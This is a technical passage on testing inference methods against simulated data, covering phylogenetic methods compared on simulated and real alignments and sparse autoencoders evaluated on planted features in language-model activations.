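Whether that is enough depends on which features of the data the researcher compares. The four-species generator with one set of branches and the one with two give exactly the same distribution of the number of changes a character needs on each tree. A filter based on the consistency index would therefore treat them alike, even though the pair-score method finds the true tree with one generator and converges on a wrong tree with the other. The species that tend to differ from the rest are not the same in the two generators, and the index does not measure this.

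O'Reilly and colleagues also take the Mk model's frequent failure to recover the generating tree as proof that their data violate the model sufficiently, but a correct model can fail too when there are too few informative characters. In Wright and Hillis's simulations, nearly a fifth of the branches were wrong at low rates even though the generator and the fitted model matched.

#### Random characters and unresolved trees

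The Bristol group then generated data without an evolutionary model. In *Probabilistic methods outperform parsimony in the phylogenetic analysis of data simulated without a probabilistic model*, Puttick, O'Reilly and colleagues (2019) used trees of 32 species with no branch lengths. They assigned some characters to a randomly chosen group on the tree and others to species that do not form a group. They kept adding characters until the consistency indices matched a target distribution based on 1,544 real data sets.

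All the methods did well with consistent characters. The Bayesian method was more accurate with inconsistent ones, although implied-weights parsimony was slightly ahead in some of the middle range. Because the generator has no shared branch lengths, these results are better evidence for the Bayesian method than the HKY simulations are.

The largest difference is due in large part to how the study measures accuracy. The error is the number of groups that appear in either the true tree or the inferred tree but not both. With 32 species, a completely unresolved tree scores 29 because it misses all 29 true groups, while a fully resolved tree with every group wrong scores 58 because it also adds 29 false ones. In the least consistent data, the Bayesian method's median score was 25 points better than that of implied-weights parsimony. For data sets of 100 two-state characters in this range, the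 median Bayesian tree had one resolved node, and the median implied-weights tree had 30. So the Bayesian method scored better mainly because it left the tree unresolved. That is sensible with such poor data, but it does not mean that the method found more of the true groups.

#### Testing the shared assumption on real data

Neither side's simulations could show whether real anatomical characters share their branch lengths. To test this, Goloboff, Pittman and colleagues divided the characters of a real data set into two parts, estimated branch lengths from each part separately, and measured how strongly the two sets of lengths were correlated. They then simulated data with shared branch lengths and the same numbers of characters to see how strong the correlation should be if the assumption held. This is a sound use of same-model data, because the simulation supplies a prediction to compare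 with real data.

Eight of the anatomical data sets had enough characters to divide by body region or organ system, which allowed 79 comparisons. In 96.2% of them, the correlation was too weak for shared branch lengths, at a significance level of 1%. The equivalent test on DNA sequences rejected shared branch lengths in 57.6% of comparisons. DNA therefore fits the assumption much better, but simulations of DNA that rely on it are not safe either. These results are limited by the use of branch lengths from models with a single speed for all characters, although Goloboff, Pittman and colleagues argue that allowing several speeds would make little difference to the correlations.

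The generator of Goloboff, Torres and Arias also failed 41 of the 79 comparisons with real data, at the looser 5% significance level, because real branch lengths are more strongly correlated than it predicts. The later paper therefore proposes an "episodic" generator, in which a character can change only in certain regions of the tree but is equally likely to change on any branch within them. When this restriction applied to half of the characters, the generator failed 27.8% of the comparisons.

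The paper then compares the methods again under both kinds of generator:

- With data from the Mk model, the Bayesian method did better. Its lead over implied-weights parsimony became much smaller when the researchers removed poorly supported groups and used a milder weighting than the Bristol group had, but it did not disappear.
- With data from the half-episodic generator, implied-weights parsimony tended to do slightly better. With 500 characters, it was slightly ahead on all four measures of performance.

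These results are more informative than either side's original test, because the generator has some support from real data and the same paper reports what happens under both. They also suggest that the choice of method matters less than the papers' titles imply. Goloboff, Pittman and colleagues describe the Bayesian program as rather robust to violations of the shared assumption, although they suspect this comes more from how it searches for and summarizes trees than from the Mk model. The episodic generator keeps some of the assumption that suits parsimony, because it still places changes evenly within each region. They conjecture that parsimony remains consistent under this generator if each character has only one boundary between regions.

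#### Letting the tree grow

*Morphological Phylogenetics Evaluated Using Novel Evolutionary Simulations* (Keating, Sansom and colleagues, 2020) lists nine simulation studies from the dispute, with their generators and recommendations. The five that use Mk or HKY generators to compare Bayesian inference with parsimony all recommend the Bayesian method, though one also recommends implied-weights parsimony. The two studies that place characters at random, one by Goloboff, Torres and Arias and the other by Puttick and colleagues, disagree with each other. Zhao and colleagues defended their image-processing networks by arguing that rankings hold when the generator changes, but that defence has little support here.

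Keating and colleagues add two generators in which the tree grows during the simulation instead of being fixed in advance. In one, lineages split and die out at random, and each character in each lineage has a 2% chance of flipping in each time step. Because that chance is the same for every character, this generator has the same structure as a two-state Mk model, including branch lengths shared by all characters.

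The other generator simulates natural selection in a population of 128 digital organisms, each a string of zeros and ones. It scores each organism's fitness by comparing its string with a set of random strings that represents the environment. Fitter organisms are more likely to reproduce, and a copy that differs enough from its ancestor counts as a new species. None of the fitted methods includes a similar process.

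Overall, the standard Bayesian consensus trees had fewer incorrect groups than the parsimony trees. Keating and colleagues trace this to how each method searches for trees and combines them. They also found that data evolved under selection had less homoplasy (repeated or reversed changes) but led to less accurate trees. This is further evidence that matching the consistency index, which measures homoplasy, doesn't make simulated data as hard to analyse as real data. They suggest researchers stop asking whether parsimony or Bayesian inference is better and instead find out how anatomy evolved, so they can build better models to fit.

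### Many genes, one simulated tree

With DNA, a researcher can sometimes compare how methods rank on simulated data with how they rank on data from real species. Aguiar and Schrago (2013), in *Conventional Simulation of Biological Sequences Leads to a Biased Assessment*, make this comparison for methods that combine many genes. The supermatrix method joins the alignments of all the genes end to end and infers one tree from the combined alignment. A supertree method infers a separate tree for each gene and then combines the trees.

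Aguiar and Schrago simulated data under the HKY+G model, with settings drawn from thousands of real alignments. Each simulated data set had 50 genes from 64 species, with all the genes evolving on the same tree. They fitted the same model to the data, then repeated the analysis with the simpler Jukes–Cantor model. The real data came from 16 mammals whose relationships they considered well established. They drew 100 sets of genes from a pool of 2,699, used a standard program to choose a substitution model for the alignments, and counted how often each method returned the accepted tree.

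The simulated results in the table are for a very uneven tree, in which species branch off one at a time and the speed of evolution varies little between branches.

| Data and fitted model | Supermatrix recovers the tree | Supertree recovers the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, same model | 100% | about 64% |
| Simulated, simpler model | slightly less | 10% |
| Real mammal genes | 60% | 82% |

The supermatrix ranks first on the simulated data, but the supertree ranks first on the real data. Fitting a simpler substitution model did not expose the problem and made the supermatrix look even better by comparison. Aguiar and Schrago call the supermatrix the only method robust to a wrong model.

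Even with a different substitution model, the simulation and the supermatrix analysis still share the assumption that all genes have the same tree. In real species, a gene's history can differ from that of the species. If two splits happen close together, different versions of a gene can survive the first split, and the descendants can inherit them in a pattern that doesn't match the order of the splits. Aguiar and Schrago note that conventional simulations leave this out, along with the insertions and deletions found in real alignments. Drawing the settings from real genes made their values realistic but didn't add these missing processes.

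The reversal does not prove that the shared tree was responsible, because the mammals also differ from the simulated species in number and in the shape of their tree. Shape matters a great deal, since all the methods recovered the truth every time on a perfectly even tree. The 100 sets are also not independent tests, because they come from the same pool of genes and all test a single tree. That tree is itself inferred, though a lot of evidence supports it. A cleaner experiment would keep the simulated tree and let the histories of individual genes vary around it. If the supermatrix then lost its lead, the shared tree would be the likely cause.

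## Simulated against real alignments: measuring the gap

The reversal between simulated genes and real mammal genes suggests that simulated alignments can be unrealistic in ways that change which method does best, but it doesn't show how unrealistic they are. Trost, Haag and colleagues (2023), in *Simulations of Sequence Evolution*, measure this by training classifiers to tell simulated alignments from real ones. If a classifier succeeds on alignments outside its training set, the simulator must be failing to reproduce some feature of real alignments. The test doesn't require knowing the true tree.

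### Training a classifier to recognize simulations

The real DNA alignments come from TreeBASE, a database of published alignments, and the protein alignments from HOGENOM, a database of gene families. After removing every position with a gap, Trost and colleagues had 7,637 DNA and 6,971 protein alignments. For each DNA alignment, they inferred a tree by maximum likelihood under a given substitution model, then simulated a new alignment on that tree with the estimated settings. The protein simulations also used trees inferred from real alignments, but always under the LG model.

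They repeated this with increasingly complex models and trained two kinds of classifier, which they developed independently, on each set of simulations:

- Boosted decision trees combine many small decision rules. They use 23 properties of each alignment, such as the share of positions that never vary and how randomly the changes are spread along the sequence.
- A convolutional neural network receives only the proportion of each letter at each position and learns for itself what to look for.

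Each classifier was trained on 90% of the alignments and scored on the rest, in ten rotations. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on real alignments and its accuracy on simulated ones, so random guessing gives about 50%.

| DNA generator | What it adds | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jukes–Cantor | All changes equally likely | 96% | 99% |
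| HKY | Unequal letter frequencies, some changes more common | 96% | 99% |
| GTR | A separate rate for each pair of letters | 94% | 93% |
| GTR+G | Positions that evolve at different speeds | 89% | 94% |
| GTR+G+I | Some positions that never change | 89% | 94% |
| GTR+G+I | Gaps copied from the real alignments | 77% | 97% |
| GTR+G+I | Simulated insertions and deletions | 94% | 97% |

| Protein generator | What it adds | Decision trees | Neural network |
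|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | All changes equally likely | 99% | 99.96% |
| WAG | Rates estimated from real proteins | 99% | 97% |
| LG | Rates from larger and more varied data | 99% | 95% |
| LG+C60 | 60 profiles of preferred amino acids for different positions | 98% | 99% |
| LG+S256 | 256 such profiles | 99% | 99.5% |
| LG+S256+G4 | Four speeds of evolution | 99% | 99% |
| LG+S256+GC | A continuous range of speeds | 98% | 99% |
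| LG+S256+GC | Simulated insertions and deletions | 99% | 99.6% |

Trost and colleagues expected the simulations to become harder to recognize as the models became more complex. That happened only in part for DNA and hardly at all for proteins. The neural network recognized the protein simulations with many profiles more easily than the plain LG ones, even though the 256 profiles come from part of the same database as the real alignments. A second simulation program gave the same result, so a fault in the first program is unlikely to be the cause.

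### What an accuracy of 95% means

With equal numbers of real and simulated alignments, an accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference. A higher accuracy sets a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two kinds of data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same property. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

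Let p be the share of real alignments that the classifier labels real, and q the share of simulated alignments that it labels real. The balanced accuracy is

a = (p + 1 − q)/2,

so p − q = 2a − 1. Being labelled real is itself a property of an alignment, and it is more common among real alignments by 2a − 1. The total variation distance must be at least that large.

An accuracy of 0.95 gives a distance of at least 0.9. For example, the classifier might label 95% of the real alignments and 5% of the simulated ones as real. The two distributions then overlap by at most 10%.

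The result is only a minimum distance, because a better classifier might detect more differences. For the DNA simulations with copied gaps, the decision trees' 77% accuracy gives a minimum of 0.54, and the neural network's 97% on the same kind of data raises it to 0.94. The neural network's scores may be slightly too high, because Trost and colleagues used the same held-out alignments to decide when to stop training and to measure accuracy.

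### Differences that matter to the tree

A small error in the model can produce a large distance. Suppose one letter makes up 25% of real sequences and 26% of simulated ones, and treat the letters as independent draws. The best classifier that uses only this letter's frequency would be right 55% of the time with 100 letters and 99% of the time with 40,000, the number in an alignment of 40 species and 1,000 positions. A likelihood program that estimates letter frequencies from the alignment would adjust to the difference.

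In real alignments, neighbouring positions tend to evolve at similar speeds, whereas the simulations spread fast and slow positions more evenly along the sequence. A measure of this correlation was the most important property for the decision trees in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Without it and five related measures of randomness, their accuracy for GTR+G+I fell from 89% to 61%, which lowers the minimum distance from 0.78 to 0.22. But standard programs for parsimony and likelihood treat each column of the alignment separately, so shuffling the columns of a real alignment would destroy the correlation without changing which evolutionary tree fits best.

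Other differences between real and simulated alignments could affect the inferred tree. Real alignments have more positions that never vary than simulated ones do, even when the simulations use GTR+G+I, which has a parameter for such positions. Trees inferred from simulated alignments also tend to have shorter branches. These differences shrink as the DNA models become more complex. But they concern how fast positions evolve, and Lemmon and Moriarty found that ignoring differences in that speed caused the largest biases in their analyses.

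For proteins, the main clue was amino acid composition. The neural network processes one position at a time and averages over the alignment, so the order of the columns can't explain its success. Trost and colleagues then tried logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, using only the overall proportion of each amino acid in the alignment. Its accuracy was more than 94% on simulations from the models with many profiles. On DNA simulated under GTR+G+I, the same approach was only 51% accurate, although the neural network reached 94%. An accuracy near 50% can therefore mean that the classifier used the wrong property.

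The protein results also show why classifier accuracy is a poor way to choose a generator. Columns simulated under LG contain slightly too many different amino acids, while those from the 256-profile model look about as varied as real ones. This variety affects tree inference because two species are more likely to arrive at the same amino acid independently when only a few can occur at a position. The 256-profile model reproduces the variety better, but its simulations are easier for a classifier to recognize because their overall composition is wrong. Trost and colleagues could not explain this error. They note that some of the differences in the protein data might come from using LG trees for every model.

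A classifier can also miss an important difference. The previous section described two generators that produced the same distribution of the number of changes on each tree, although one of them led a model-based method to the wrong tree. A classifier given only those numbers would do no better than chance at telling the generators apart. Even a perfect classifier that examines one alignment at a time could not tell whether 50 genes share a tree, the assumption that may have favoured the supermatrix method.

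Low accuracy can also have more ordinary causes. Several times, Trost and colleagues' simulations seemed realistic only because the network was poorly trained, which they fixed by adjusting its settings. Both classifiers also did worse on alignments with little information about the tree. Nearly identical sequences give a classifier or a tree-building program little to use.

### Building simulations from real sequences

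The lowest accuracy in the two tables above, 77%, came from simulations with gaps copied from real alignments. In both the real alignments and these simulations, changes were concentrated near the two ends. The substitution model treats all positions alike, so this pattern must have come from the copied gaps. Copying made the simulated data harder for the decision trees to distinguish from real alignments, but it did not improve the model of how gaps arise.

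Zeng's thesis *SimTeller*, deposited at the Australian National University in July 2026, takes more of the simulation from real data. It estimates the sequence at the root of the tree from the sequences at the tips (ancestral sequence reconstruction) and combines this with mixture models, which allow different positions to evolve under different substitution models. Zeng assembled root sequences and mixture-model settings for 30,773 real DNA alignments.

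The existing classifiers from Seqsharp, Trost and colleagues' project, generally failed to recognize the new simulations. Zeng takes this as a sign that the gap has shrunk, which is plausible, since the clues those classifiers had learned were evidently less useful. But the new simulations might have faults that the old ones did not. A failed classifier only gives a lower bound near 0 on the distance between simulated and real alignments, so the actual distance could be any size. Finding new faults requires training a new classifier on the new simulations.

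Zeng trained new classifiers, also called SimTeller, and found that they were more robust than Seqsharp and worked better on independent data and under changed conditions. More realistic training data therefore seems to have helped the classifiers recognize simulations. Zeng suggests that such data may also help other machine-learning methods in phylogenetics, such as networks that infer trees. That needs a separate test, because an improvement in recognizing simulations doesn't necessarily make a network better at finding the right tree.

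### Posterior predictive checks

A researcher with a single real alignment can't train a classifier on thousands of others like it, but can still check whether the fitted model produces data that resemble it. Bollback (2002), in *Bayesian model adequacy and choice in phylogenetics*, presented a Bayesian method for doing this, known as a posterior predictive check. *The Expected Behaviors of Posterior Predictive Tests and Their Unexpected Interpretation* (2024) describes four steps:

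1. Fit the model to the real data to obtain many plausible trees and settings.
2. Simulate a new data set from each of a large number of these.
3. Calculate a test statistic for the real data and for every simulated data set.
4. See where the real value falls among the simulated ones.

A common rule is to reject the model if the real value lies outside the middle 95% of the simulated values. The simulated data come from the fitted model, as in an inverse crime, but here the researcher compares them with real data to find the mismatch.

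In the four-species example from the previous section, likelihood with five equal branches converged on the wrong tree. On any tree, that model predicts that species B and D match as often as A and C do, but in the data B and D match in 75.6% of characters and A and C in 51.6%. With 100 characters, the model would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14 percentage points, so a gap of 24 points would usually reveal the problem, even to a researcher who didn't know the true tree.

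The result depends on the statistic chosen. *Suppression of long-branch attraction artefacts in the animal phylogeny* (2007) uses the average number of different amino acids in a column, a kind of variety that the 256-profile model reproduces well. Trost and colleagues' decision trees use a statistic from Bollback's method as one of their 23 properties. The classifier test is similar to a posterior predictive check, except that the classifier learns from thousands of alignments which properties to compare.

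Statistics calculated from the alignment can reveal errors that have no effect on the tree. *Detection of implausible phylogenetic inferences using posterior predictive assessment of model fit* (Brown, 2014) therefore proposed statistics that compare the inferences themselves. The researcher analyses every simulated alignment like the real one and compares the resulting trees, for example by their total length. In Brown's simulations, these tests rejected the inferred tree lengths or branching orders more often when the model gave biased answers. These statistics take more computation than those calculated from the alignment, because every simulated alignment needs its own Bayesian analysis. The 2024 study of these tests used 501 simulated data sets for the tree statistics and 1,001 for the alignment statistics.

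Two virus outbreaks illustrate Brown's point that some poorly fitting models still give reliable answers. In *Phylodynamic Model Adequacy Using Posterior Predictive Simulations*, Duchene, Bouckaert and colleagues (2018) check models of how an epidemic shapes the tree of a virus. They estimate quantities such as R₀, the number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. They compare a model with constant rates of spread and recovery to one in which the supply of susceptible people runs down.

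For the 2009 influenza pandemic, the constant-rate model failed a check on the relative lengths of outer and inner branches and gave an R₀ of 1.02. The other model passed all four checks and gave an R₀ of 3.01 at the start of the pandemic. The estimates differ partly because the constant-rate model uses one rate for both the rise and the decline. For Ebola in 2014, the constant-rate model described the tree well and the other failed two checks, but their R₀ estimates were almost the same, at 1.60 and 1.59. Duchene and colleagues suggest that the models behave alike when many people are still susceptible.

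Duchene and colleagues' method starts from a single inferred tree, which creates a problem close to an inverse crime. If the sequences contain little information, the prior largely determines the tree, and a model that matches the prior will appear to fit. They advise using informative sequences and checking how much the prior affects the result.

### Evolution in the laboratory

Most real alignments record only the outcome of evolution. In a laboratory experiment, researchers also know the starting sequence, the number of rounds and the conditions of selection. *Modeling Protein Evolution via Generative Inference* (Di Bari, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses four such experiments to test three ways of simulating protein evolution. In each experiment, researchers started with one protein and, over 8 to 20 rounds, repeatedly mutated its gene, grew bacteria carrying the variants in an antibiotic,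 and copied the survivors' genes.

All three simulations estimate how well a variant works from a statistical model of related natural proteins:

- Independent chains start from the original protein and mutate separately, so they have no common history after the start.
- Chains on a tree follow a tree that Di Bari and colleagues inferred from the experiment's final sequences.
- A population simulation repeats rounds of mutation, selection and copying, as the experiment does.

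Di Bari and colleagues adjusted each simulation to match the final round's average number of differences from the starting protein and average score from the statistical model. All three simulations then reproduced the full distributions of these two quantities reasonably well. In one experiment, they also matched the distributions at round 10 when run with the settings from round 20 for half the simulated time.

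The simulations differed in properties that Di Bari and colleagues had not used to adjust them. The independent chains produced too few closely related sequences and too few short branches at the tips of the tree. The other two simulations came much closer to the real data. This is better evidence for the population simulation than for the chains on a tree, which had been given a tree inferred from the data they were meant to reproduce.

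A tree-building method tested on the independent chains would have almost no branching history to recover, even though the chains match the experiment in two basic respects.

The population simulation reproduced common mutations more accurately than the others, but rare ones less accurately. In much longer runs it stayed close to the starting protein, whereas the independent chains eventually became about as varied as natural proteins. It also produced sudden rises in the frequency of individual mutations, as theory predicts when a beneficial mutation spreads through a population. Di Bari and colleagues expect longer experiments with more frequent sequencing to show the same pattern, but existing experiments do not record enough rounds to check this.

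The experiments also do not record which sequence descended from which, so Di Bari and colleagues had to infer the laboratory trees with a standard program and substitution model. Errors in that step could affect the comparison of branch lengths. The distances between pairs of sequences come directly from the data, so they avoid this problem, and they too are evidence against the independent chains.

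## Sparse autoencoders tested on planted features

Researchers who study language models can record a network's internal signals exactly and in any quantity, but nobody has a list of the features those signals represent. Researchers often look for the features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). To test whether an SAE finds the right ones, they build artificial signals from features they have chosen, usually with the same formula that the SAE uses to rebuild its input.

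### Activations, superposition and the autoencoder

An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of a network computes for one piece of input, such as a word. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it responds to several unrelated things.

The linear superposition hypothesis explains this. It holds that the network represents each feature, such as "this text is in French", by a direction in activation space, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. If only a few features are present at once, a layer can use many more directions than it has dimensions, though overlapping directions interfere with each other.

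An SAE tries to undo the sum in two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into a longer list z, whose entries are called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction that the SAE has learned for latent j, and σ is a simple function that sets many latents to zero. (Many versions also add a constant vector to x̂.) In the original design, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, a function known as ReLU, and training minimizes |x − x̂|² + λΣ|zⱼ|. The second term penalizes activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from few latents. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways:

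- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so k is only an average.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets it to zero below that.
- Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of directions, and each set has to rebuild the activation without the larger ones.

### The generator beside the decoder

To make artificial activations, a researcher picks directions fⱼ, draws weights aⱼ that are mostly zero, and computes x = Σ aⱼfⱼ. The autoencoder's decoder uses the same formula. The table compares the data generator and the decoder for a typical test.

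| | Generator | SAE | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How features combine | Weighted sum | Weighted sum | Yes |
| Anything besides features | Usually nothing | At most a constant | Nearly |
| Features active at once | Few | Few | Yes |
| Average number active | Chosen by the researcher | Chosen through k or λ | Often |
| Total number of features | Chosen by the researcher | Size of the dictionary | Often |
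| Sign of the weights | Usually positive | Positive or zero | Usually |
| Where the weights come from | Random draws | One pass through the encoder | No |

The decoder therefore has the kind of built-in exact solution that Colton and Kress warned about. If the dictionary is large enough to hold all the planted features, setting dⱼ = fⱼ and zⱼ = aⱼ reconstructs every artificial activation exactly. A real network may have no such solution, for example if some of its features lie on curves.

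The encoder has no counterpart in the generator. Classical sparse coding searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. An SAE computes all its latents at once with the same formula for every input, which is much faster but less accurate. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortized sparse inference, and the loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap.

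*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, whose directions (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5) point to the corners of a triangle. The SAE has all three directions exactly right and also uses them in its encoder. The true weights are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), but the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0).

Part of this error is unavoidable. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every weight leaves the activation unchanged, and weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0) would have produced the same data. As with Wirgin's mirror, the measurement has more than one explanation. A search for sparse weights would find (0.4, 0.2, 0).

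The rest of the error comes from the encoder, which would return (0.3, 0, 0) even if the true weights were (0.4, 0.2, 0). The encoder computes the first latent by measuring how far the activation extends along the first direction. The second feature points partly the opposite way, so its weight of 0.2 lowers the result from 0.4 to 0.3. Tilting the encoder's weights towards the second feature would correct this, but it would double the error whenever the third feature was active with the first. The right correction depends on which other feature is active, but the encoder has only one set of weights for each latent.

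When only one feature is active, there is no interference from other active features to correct. Cui and colleagues prove that a simplified SAE, without biases or a sparsity penalty, fully recovers the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two are almost never active together. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that once two or more features can be active, an encoder of this kind can't return the right feature weights for every input, even where an exact search could.

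O'Neill and colleagues also use planted features to study the SAE's encoder and decoder separately. They mainly use 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. In one experiment the methods receive the true directions and only have to find the weights, and in another they receive the true weights as training targets. More elaborate encoders recovered the weights substantially more accurately with little extra computation. These experiments use same-model data to find which part of a method is failing, as the step-by-step checks of EIT software do.

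A planted-feature test shares less with the method it tests than Siltanen's shared-grid test did, because the SAE's encoder has to learn an approximate inverse and can fail to.

### Three thousand features in a hundred dimensions

These tests go back to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass known sparse features through a narrow layer and then rebuild them. Later that year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested SAEs on artificial activations in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) cite both in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and say that such earlier tests typically used only about two features per dimension.

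Korznikov and colleagues use 32 features per dimension because that is a common ratio for SAEs on real models. Researchers choose that ratio when they set the dictionary's size, and nobody has counted the features in a real layer.

The simulated data contain 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, with random directions and strengths near 1, and no noise. The features fire independently, and on average 20 are active at once. Every SAE has 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings match the planted data. A feature counts as recovered if one of the learned directions has a cosine above 0.8 with it, where 1 means identical directions. In 100 dimensions, this practically never happens by chance.

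In the first test, every feature fires on 0.625% of inputs. In the second, the firing rates follow a long-tailed distribution like those in real models, ranging from about 0.0003% to 6%. Both tests average about 20 active features per input.

| Design | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
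| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When the rates are equal, model mismatch can't explain why three of the four designs fail. Missing information can't explain it either, since TopK found nearly all the directions in the same kind of data. The other three must fail because of how they compute their latents or how they train. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit, which gives training fewer ways to settle on a different set of directions.

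TopK's advantage does not come from matching the generator more closely. The number of active features typically varies by four or five from input to input, and BatchTopK allows for this variation, whereas TopK always keeps exactly 20.

The encoder's task is difficult in this set-up even with the right directions. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1. Overlaps with the 20 active features then give each inactive feature a reading that varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would give a reading above 1, which is higher than a typical active feature's reading. An encoder that only measured along each true direction would therefore often pick the wrong features. The recovery score compares only directions, so TopK's 99.9% does not show that it found the right weights.

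#### What an explained variance of 0.67 is worth

With equal rates, the three failing designs still explain about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues write that researchers would normally take this as reasonably strong reconstruction. The figure is less impressive when compared with what an untrained dictionary could explain.

If we draw 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and pick the 20 closest to a given activation, their average cosine with the activation is about 0.28. The part of their sum that lies along the activation has a squared length of about (20 × 0.28)², or 31. The remaining parts point in unrelated directions and contribute a squared length of about 18. With the best overall scale, the sum explains 31/(31 + 18), or about 63%, of the activation's squared length.

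So 0.67 is close to what random directions achieve. With so many directions to choose from, 20 of them can approximate almost any activation fairly well, whatever features it was made from. An untrained dictionary of the same size is a useful comparison for any reconstruction score, and it can be used without knowing the true features.

#### One change to the generator

Changing the firing rates made TopK miss more than half of the features it had recovered before, even though the activations were still sparse weighted sums and the dictionary size and L0 still matched their true values. A researcher who had tested TopK only with equal rates would have reported that it was nearly perfect.

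The drop looks smaller if we weight features by how often they fire. Half of the planted features now fire on fewer than one input in 2,000, and Korznikov and colleagues find that the SAEs recover almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The most frequent 43%, matching the share TopK recovered, produce about 99% of all firings, so TopK could be missing very little of what happens on a typical input. For the other three designs, the matching share is the most frequent 7–9%, which produce about 50–59% of firings. A safety researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one that signals deception, would still care about the 57% that TopK missed.

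One reason for this pattern is that the SAE is trained to minimize average reconstruction error, and a feature that fires on three inputs in a million hardly affects that average. The rarest features may also appear too few times in the training data for any method to learn them.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that since three designs fail in such a simple test, a more realistic one would only be harder. Their own results don't fully support this, because the other three designs recovered 7–9% of the features with the more realistic long-tailed rates and almost none without them. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that making the features independent is another simplification. *SynthSAEBench*, a later benchmark, adds correlations between features.

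#### Matching the dictionary size but not the sparsity

A smaller test shows how much depends on L0. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) plants 256 features in 64 dimensions, with eight active on average, and trains an SAE of the original ReLU design with a penalty on activity. In most of the experiments, some features fire only when a partner does, but in one setting all features are independent and the SAE has exactly 256 latents.

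In that setting, the reconstruction was almost perfect in all 20 runs, but no learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 or higher with any planted feature. The SAE used about 123 latents per input, 15 times the true number. Each activation has only 64 dimensions, so 123 latents can reconstruct it from almost any well-spread set of directions. Training could therefore achieve good reconstruction without finding the planted features.

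Other penalties helped only slightly. With 256 latents, the best results came from a setting where half of the features had partners. In that setting, an average of about 23 features had a learned direction with a cosine of at least 0.90, and doubling the training time made no real difference. Plascencia then ran 3,300 more fits with a faster and more common training procedure, and none recovered the full set of features. A third of those fits could not have done so because they had only 128 latents. The best setting, with 512 latents, matched 4.6% of the features.

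Plascencia's standard is stricter than that of Korznikov and colleagues, because a match requires a cosine of 0.95 and full recovery requires all 256 features. All his runs use a single draw of the planted directions. But the independent case usefully complements the larger test. Plascencia's generator and decoder have the same form and the same number of features. The L0 is wrong because the researcher can set it only indirectly, through the penalty, and on real activations nobody knows the right L0.

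### Random directions on real activations

Without ground truth, researchers judge SAEs on real models by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues test whether those scores depend on learning the right directions. They train SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and hold part of each SAE at or near its random starting values while training adjusts the rest:

- The frozen decoder keeps all its directions fixed.
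- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its weights fixed, while training adjusts its thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs. Probing measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the one or five latents most closely associated with it. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

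| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

They also score interpretability automatically. One language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The fully trained SAE scores 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scores 0.88.

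Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, which is somewhat too strong. The abstract reports baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both, but the two baseline scores come from different baselines. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. Across two designs and three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. In two of the three layers, causal editing scores were near 0.5 for every version, so those comparisons provide little evidence either way.

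The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction, so the SAE can't align with it exactly. But a direction that moves as far as it is allowed can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can carry a lot of information about a real feature, which may explain why this version does so well at reconstruction and editing. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner control, although the version in the table uses directions drawn to match the overall spread of the real activations.

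In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that the baselines still learn their thresholds and whichever part is not frozen. They also cite an earlier test in which Makelov and colleagues tried to control how GPT-2 small, an older language model, identifies the indirect object of a sentence by editing a few latents. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than a trained one, so some tests do detect learned directions.

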